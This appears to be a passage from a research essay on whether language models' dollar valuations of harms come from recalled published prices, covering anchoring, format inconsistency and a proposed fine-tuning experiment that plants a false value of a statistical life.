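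Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that asking questions in yes-or-no form significantly changed models' answers in English, German and Polish. But the effect need not favor yes. Under one rewording of the question about an hour's delay, Haiku's price reached the $25 limit for most countries, so it must have turned down nearly every payment. The size of the tax could also influence the vote. *Willingness to pay for basic research* (2016) notes that some people treat the amount in such a question as a sign of the good's quality, and a model might likewise take a $3,000 tax as a sign of a serious program.

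A forced yes or no can also hide that a model has no firm view. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that it depended, and they did so between 48% and 100% of the time when asked about their preferences in general terms. Adding a third option to the river vote would show whether Haiku's yes at $3,000 was a recommendation or a default.

#### Formats that should agree by arithmetic

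Valuations are just as unstable when models choose hotels instead of voting on taxes. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels and calculated what each would pay for a guest rating one point higher out of ten. Six of them repeated the task in four altered formats. Reasoning before choosing lowered the amount in every model that completed that version, and Phi-4 Mini's fell from $1,020 to $147 a night. Reasoning had raised the amounts in the river study, so it doesn't simply make models more generous or more careful. The models kept roughly the same order from most to least willing to pay, with rank correlations of at least 0.60 between the altered and original formats.

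The most direct test of a single stored price compares two ways of asking about the same items. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for the most a described user would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They also showed the models two items with listed prices and asked how far the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between the two.

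As an invented example, suppose a model says the user would pay at most $300 for room X, listed at $200, and $380 for room Y, listed at $250. Room Y then offers a surplus of $130 and room X one of $100:

($380 − $250) − ($300 − $200) = $30

If the model is asked directly how much Y's price could rise, its answer should be $30. If the answer is $70, no single pair of stored values fits all the model's answers.

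Such mismatches were too large to be noise in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 12.5%, the two methods clearly favored different items. Even the best possible set of values for each model left typical errors of 2% to 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The answers therefore come fairly close to what a stored price would produce for flights and apartments, but not for hotels.

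These gaps are evidence against the idea that a model recalls one price for a good and uses it however the question is asked. A model could still recall a price when asked an open question and judge a vote in some other way. The gaps also don't show that models lack values that people have, because people are inconsistent between formats too, and Ford and colleagues did not put their questions to people.

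### A rule of thumb would pass every test

Alexander and Kling raise the most serious objection to their own tests, the rule of thumb based on income and distance. Here is an invented rule of this kind: recommend up to 2% of income for an improvement that includes the home watershed, halve that for a distant one, and add 50% if the waters reach Level 2. For a household earning $75,000, it gives:

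- **Tax:** for a one-level improvement at home, the limit is $1,500, so support falls to zero above it.
- **Nesting:** reaching Level 2 is worth $2,250 and reaching Level 3 is worth $1,500.
- **Distance:** the distant watershed is worth $750, half as much as the home one.
- **Area:** the whole region is also worth $1,500, which passes because the test requires only that the value doesn't fall.
- **Income:** at $35,000 the limit drops to $700.

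A strict 2% share has an income elasticity of exactly 1, so it can't explain the models' higher estimates, but a small change to the rule can. A limit of 5% of any income above $25,000 gives $500 at an income of $35,000 and $2,500 at $75,000, which is an elasticity of 2.1.

Whether such a rule counts as recall depends on where the model got the share. If it took the 2% from a published survey, its money scale is borrowed, as in hypothesis 2. If it inferred the share from how people talk about taxes and household budgets, hypothesis 3 fits better. Models may also have been trained on enough survey economics to give answers that pass a scope test.

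### A proposal for telling a rule from weighing

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) sets out psychologists' precise descriptions of simple decision rules. A *one-reason rule* checks features in order of importance and decides on the first one that differs. *Tallying* counts how many features favor each option. A *weighted sum* lets a large advantage on one feature make up for disadvantages on others. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fitted a model of this general kind to language models' choices, then compared how well it and two simple rules predicted choices that the researchers had set aside. The proposal here is to apply the same idea to dollar valuations, which nobody appears to have done.

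The researcher would first collect valuations in which only income, distance and the improvement vary, and find the simplest formula that predicts them. The next scenarios would keep those three things fixed and change a detail that the formula ignores. With the 2% rule and an income of $75,000, the predictions would be:

| Change to the scenario | Fixed share of income | Weighing the scenario |
|---|---|---|
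| The state will pay for the same cleanup if the vote fails | $1,500 | Close to $0 |
| The household will move abroad next year | $1,500 | Much lower |
| The town starts drawing its drinking water from the river | $1,500 | Higher |
| The office that collects the tax moves to a distant city | $1,500 | No change |

The last change is designed to detect a rule that reacts to words about distance. If the model's answers stay near $1,500 in the first three cases, it is probably using the rule. If they move as in the last column, the rule alone can't explain them. The researcher should set the formula and the expected changes in advance, and use a separate conversation for each scenario.

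A second stage would ask the model to choose between two programs, to see how it combines features. Suppose program A is closer to home, while program B costs less and cleans more river. A one-reason rule that puts distance first always picks A, and tallying always picks B. A model that weighs the features should pick A when B is 500 miles away, and B when B is only two miles farther than A.

The test can reject a particular rule but not every rule, because someone can always add another exception, such as one for drinking water or for a household about to move. Following a rule with enough exceptions is mostly the same as weighing the scenario. A model that weighs every detail could still take the scale of its dollar values from a published figure, and a researcher would have to change that figure to find out.

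## Putting a new price into the prompt or the training

A researcher can test whether a model's valuations depend on a published price by changing that price while keeping the goods the same. If only the repriced good gets a new valuation, the model is probably repeating prices item by item. If all its valuations change but stay in the same order, it probably uses that price to set its overall dollar scale. The researcher can change the price in the prompt, which takes little work, or in the training text, which comes closer to testing where a valuation came from. Psychologists first ran the prompt version on people.

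### Random prices for real goods

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products without mentioning their prices, which averaged about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, then stated the most they would pay. The researchers could pick one of the answers at random and carry out the sale.

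| Product | Average WTP, lowest fifth of numbers | Average WTP, highest fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.3 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 |

The number greatly changed the amounts, but more than 95% of the students still valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination *coherent arbitrariness*.

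The order of unrelated products was less stable. Students with the lowest numbers valued the book above the rare wine, and those with the highest numbers did the reverse. The chocolates ranked fourth in the lowest group and last in the highest. This may be noise, since each group had only 11 students, but a test on models should still include unrelated harms, such as a broken wrist and a leaked medical record.

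Ariely and colleagues explain the pattern with a student whose number is 25. The student might accept any price from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one, so they could answer either way when asked whether they would buy each at $25. If they say yes to the average wine, then to be consistent they must also say yes to the rare one and state a maximum of at least $25 for both. The first answer is partly arbitrary, and the later ones follow from it. A model could keep its later answers consistent with its first in this way within one conversation, but not across separate ones.

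The researchers also tested something without a market price, an unpleasant noise played through headphones. People who first considered hearing it again for 10 cents later asked for an average of 40 cents per noise, and those who first considered 50 cents asked for 60.

Later studies mostly found weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the product experiment with 78 students in a laboratory and found that the correlations between the random number and willingness to pay (WTP) were all close to zero. They also found no effect on the valuation of lotteries.

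Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, ran three more experiments and pooled them with earlier ones. Across 30 items in five studies, the average correlation between the random number and willingness to pay was 0.27, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original study. Raising the number by one dollar raised willingness to pay by about 23 cents. In their first experiment, all five groups of random numbers gave a higher average for a fancy dinner than for a normal one, and for the keyboard than for the mouse. Random numbers therefore seem to shift people's prices without reordering similar goods, though a threefold shift is unusually large.

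Yoon and colleagues could not explain the differences between studies by how the researchers recruited people or generated the anchors, but the range of the anchors did matter. For chocolates, 91% of people would pay less than $25, so a higher anchor could make little further difference. Anchors for a model should likewise be amounts it might plausibly give without one.

### How strongly numbers pull models

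Researchers use two standard designs to test for anchoring in models. In one, the model first says whether a quantity is higher or lower than the anchor, then estimates it. In the other, the prompt just mentions an unrelated number, such as the result of a slot machine, before the question. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, used both with 11 models, asking each question 100 times per condition. For the first design they calculated an index:

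anchoring index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and 1 means that the answers moved as far as the anchors did. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. Here are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Anchoring index, comparison question | Average change in answer, unrelated number | Questions clearly affected, both designs |
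|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 62% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 23% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 16% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 11% | 27% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 0.32 | 8% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 11% | 25% |

These figures probably overstate the effect. Two sampled answers to the same question differ somewhat even without an anchor, and Huang and colleagues ignore the sign of each difference, so they count a random change away from the anchor as much as one towards it. The ranking of models is more believable, with larger models and those that reason before answering affected least. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, also found less anchoring in reasoning models during simulated price negotiations.

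Most of these models are now old. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer ones on 50 factual questions, with anchors 1.5 times the true answer and the true answer divided by 1.5. The index uses logarithms, which suits quantities of very different sizes. In an invented case, the true answer is 10, and a model answers 10.5 after the high anchor of 15 and 9.5 after the low anchor of 6.67:

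ln(10.5 / 9.5) / ln(15 / 6.67) ≈ 0.12

When the prompt attributed the anchors to a random number generator, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices, and gpt-oss-120b's was 0.04. The much smaller Qwen3 8B scored 0.95, so its answers followed the random numbers almost completely. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered Qwen3's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20, so this method doesn't reduce anchoring in every model.

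All these questions have correct answers, and a random number may have little effect on a strong model because the model has learned those answers. A dollar valuation has no correct answer, so the low scores don't show that anchors would have little effect on the same models when they price a harm.

#### Where the anchor acts inside the network

A language model processes text in a series of *layers*, each using the results of earlier ones. To find where the anchor takes effect in Llama 3.1 8B, Huang and colleagues disrupted the model's internal activity, then restored it one place at a time to see where doing so brought back the original answer. Across ten questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the layers before the middle. They conclude that anchoring is shallow and that later reasoning can dilute it.

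The location differs between models. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice ones with nine options, including the correct answer and the anchor. They measured how strongly the model favored the correct option over the anchor option:

m = score of the correct option − score of the anchor option

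The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that account for the fall in *m* when an anchor appears in the prompt. Connections between components explained the fall better than the components alone. The important connections started mostly in the middle and later layers in two Qwen models, but in earlier layers in two Llama models. High and low anchors shared about two thirds of the most important connections. The models are small, with 7 to 8 billion weights each, and the study doesn't cover free-text answers.

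The probabilities a model gives to possible answers can show a shift too small to change its final answer, and reading them doesn't require looking inside the network. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) read the probability that six small models gave to every answer from 0% to 100%, and found that a higher anchor usually raised the average of this distribution. For dollar valuations, researchers could use the same method to compare the probabilities of a fixed list of amounts with and without a price in the prompt.

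### Do well-known prices resist anchors?

Owusu and colleagues report that two of them had earlier found that models resist anchors when they are confident, even if wrong, and are susceptible when their confidence is low, even if right. This suggests that an anchor should shift a model's dollar valuation less for a good whose reference price the model recalls confidently than for a good without a known price. For example, an anchor should have little effect on the amount for a statistical death in the United States, and more on the amount for a year in which all food tastes of soap. This prediction appears to be untested for dollar valuations.

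To test this, a researcher would measure an anchoring index for each good and estimate:

anchoring index = a + b × K + error

K is the share of recall probes in which the model gives its most frequent figure, whether or not that figure is correct, since a confident false memory should also make the valuation less sensitive to the anchor. *b* should be negative. The anchors need to be equally far from the model's unanchored answer in each case, for instance 1.5 times that answer and that answer divided by 1.5. The goods also need to be equally familiar, because a model might be more confident about a familiar harm for reasons unrelated to its price.

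The evidence that knowledge protects models against anchors is mixed. Jhang left GPT-6.1 Sol and two versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash out of the formal anchoring tests after a trial run suggested that they already knew too many of the answers, which fits this idea. But related information that doesn't include the answer may not help. When Huang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B useful background facts, the share of questions affected by anchors rose from 35% to 51%, and for Qwen2.5 7B it stayed at 40%.

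The closest experiment on people goes against the prediction. Before giving participants random prices, Yoon and colleagues asked some of them to recall what they had paid for the same or similar products. The random prices influenced these participants about as much as the others, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a somewhat weaker effect. A vague memory of an old purchase is a weaker reference point than an official figure repeated in thousands of documents, so the prediction could still hold for models even if it fails for people.

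If the prediction is right, valuations that no anchor can move may be the most likely to come from published prices. A researcher who kept only the stable valuations, assuming they were the model's own, could be selecting recalled prices instead.

### A price in the prompt is also information

A model that changes its valuation after seeing a new price isn't always biased. If a prompt lists a hotel room at $900, the model can reasonably infer that the room is better than one at $200. Models predicted human-rights awards better when they were given the sums that applicants had claimed, so ignoring those sums would have been a mistake.

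Gui and Toubia (2023) showed how this confounds simulated demand curves in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They changed a product's price in the prompt and asked the model whether a customer would buy it. A real experiment can raise one price and leave the rest of the shop unchanged, but a model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out, and a higher price can lead it to assume higher prices at competitors too. The resulting demand curves were implausibly flat. Stating the competitor's price removes that guess but gives the model a reference point, and demand then drops in a step at that price.

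Both problems carry over to dollar valuations. If a prompt says that an agency values a statistical death at $1.4 million, a model may infer that the country is poor or that the figure is decades old, and lower its other amounts accordingly. Specifying the country, year and average income in the prompt rules out those inferences but makes the figure more prominent. When asked to vote on whether to pay for a safety measure, the model might then stop voting yes at exactly $1.4 million per death prevented.

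Jhang's design separates the pull of a number from the information it carries. The same anchors appear once as the output of a random number generator and once as figures from a reliable source, and the difference between the two indices measures the effect of the source. Suppose the model in the invented case above answers 12 and 8 when the anchors of 15 and 6.67 come from a reliable source:

ln(12 / 8) / ln(15 / 6.67) = 0.50

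The source then accounts for 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38 of the index. According to Jhang, the models did not respond uniformly to the two descriptions.

People sometimes treat uninformative numbers as informative. Yoon and colleagues cite two experiments in which 34% and 15% of participants thought their social security number was informative about a price. They also cite a study in which a precise anchor such as $29.75 moved price estimates more than a round one such as $30, but only when the anchor was relevant to the price. The two descriptions should therefore use exactly the same digits.

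For dollar valuations, a researcher could place one of these sentences before questions about a death, a lost finger and a leaked home address:

| Sentence in the prompt | What a change in the amounts would measure |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing; this gives the baseline |
| A random number generator produced 1,400,000 | The pull of the number alone |
| A US agency currently values a statistical death at $1.4 million | The pull of the number plus the information |
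| The same, but the agency has withdrawn the figure because of an arithmetic error | Any pull that remains once the figure is known to be wrong |

The amount for the address is the most informative, because addresses don't appear in the sentence. If that amount falls when the prompt includes the agency's figure but not when it includes the random number, the model has used the value of a statistical life (VSL) to set its money scale. This would show that a model can take its scale from a prompt, but not that its usual scale came from a VSL in its training text. Testing that requires changing the training.

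### Installing a known preference

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that training can give a model a chosen trade-off and that a researcher can recover it from the model's choices. Their models chose between two investments, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. Each investment has the value:

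V = return − β × (standard deviation² + return²)

The number β measures dislike of risk. Llama 3.1 8B originally had a β of about 0.009. Researchers *fine-tuned* (further trained) two copies of the model, one towards β = 0.0001 and the other towards β = 0.0045.

The training text never said "be cautious". For each pair of investments, the researchers calculated how strongly a chooser with the target β would favor option A:

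log(probability of A / probability of B) = κ × (value of A − value of B)

κ sets how consistently the chooser picks the better option. Training adjusted the weights to bring the model's log odds close to this target. The researchers then estimated β from the model's choices on pairs it had not seen in training.

Take an invented choice between A, with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and B, with 12% and 40%:

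- β = 0.0001: A is worth 5 − 0.01 = 4.99, and B is worth 12 − 0.17 = 11.83
- β = 0.0045: A is worth 5 − 0.56 = 4.44, and B is worth 12 − 7.85 = 4.15

The first copy should almost always choose B, while the second should slightly favor A.

The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456, which are 13% below and 1% above the targets. Buchanan and Foster's standard errors give 95% confidence intervals of about 0.000081 to 0.000093 and 0.00453 to 0.00459, which exclude the targets, although they write that both targets lie within the intervals. The misses matter little in practice because the two copies' preferences differ by a factor of about 50.

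This is strong evidence that the method can recover a known preference, which no study of an ordinary model can provide. But the test was favorable to the method, because the training and the estimation used the same formula and the same kind of choice, and the model answered with a single letter without reasoning. The experiment doesn't show whether the new attitude to risk would affect insurance advice or a dollar valuation.

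It also provides little evidence about recall, because the researchers trained the model on choice odds rather than on text that states a price. A model might learn from a document that an agency uses a certain VSL but never apply that figure to its own choices.

### Planting a false value of a statistical life

A proposed experiment would test whether a price in the training text affects a model's valuations. It needs a model whose weights are available for further training. The researcher writes several hundred varied documents, such as mock guidelines, news stories and textbook passages, that give a false VSL for the US Department of Transportation. The researcher then trains one copy of the model on documents that give the VSL as $4.3 million, and another copy on the same documents with the figure changed to $43 million. The researcher should first check that neither amount is a real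 official value.

Training two copies of the model, each on a different planted figure, is better than training one because both copies receive the same amount of new text about safety and money. The two sets of documents differ only in the dollar figure, so a consistent difference between the copies' valuations must come from that figure. The documents should not price any other harm, express injuries as fractions of the VSL, or argue that the figure is too high or too low.

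The design also needs these checks:

- **Recall probe:** each copy should give its planted figure when asked for the department's VSL. If it still answers $14.2 million, the planting has failed and the valuations can't test anything.
- **Unrelated number:** two more copies train on documents in which $4.3 million or $43 million is the cost of a bridge. If their valuations differ as much, the cause is exposure to the number and not its meaning as a VSL.
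- **Choices without money:** each copy chooses which of two harms to prevent. These choices should stay the same, since the documents say nothing about which harm is worse.
- **Known preference:** two further copies train on choice odds that imply $4.3 million and $43 million per death, as in the investment study. If the valuation questions can't tell these copies apart, they are too insensitive to detect a planted price.
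- **Repeated training:** several runs with different random settings show how much valuations vary by chance.

The valuation questions, asked separately from the probe, should not mention the department. The result is the ratio between the two copies' amounts for each harm. The three hypotheses about the source of a valuation predict different ratios:

| Amount in the $43 million copy divided by amount in the $4.3 million copy | Separate published prices | Borrowed money scale | Trade-offs learned from text in general |
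|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing a statistical death | 10 | 10 | about 1 |
| Leaked home address | 1 | 10 | about 1 |
| Illegally copied book | 1 | 10 | about 1 |

The address and the book are better tests than injuries, because a model that has memorized the department's injury fractions could multiply them by the new VSL, which would also raise its injury values tenfold.

Real results would probably fall in between. Suppose one copy values the leaked address at $800 and the other at $2,000. The ratio is 2.5, and its logarithm gives the share of the planted change that reached the valuation:

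log(2.5) / log(10) ≈ 0.4

If that share is about 0.4 for every harm, the VSL is one of several influences on the money scale. If it is near 1 for the death and near 0 for the other harms, the model is repeating the VSL as its price for the death.

A false VSL is unlikely to change the order of the amounts, because a death would have the highest value at either price. The researcher could test the ordering by planting a price that contradicts it, such as a compensation schedule that pays $90 for a lost finger. A model that repeats separate prices would then value the finger below a leaked address, which it prices at $1,000, but would still choose to prevent the loss of the finger when no money is involved. Under the other two hypotheses, the finger should stay above the address.

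Even if the ratio were near 1 for every harm, the model might still take its scale from another source, such as average wages or court awards. Testing for this would require planting false figures for those too. The model might also have learned the false VSL as an isolated fact, too late in training to affect valuations it had already formed from other text.

Even a large effect would show only that a price in the training text can move a model's valuations. The original model's valuations could still have come from elsewhere. A researcher could test this more directly by training small models from scratch on text with every VSL replaced by a higher or lower one. That would cost much more and would still miss the official figure's indirect influence.
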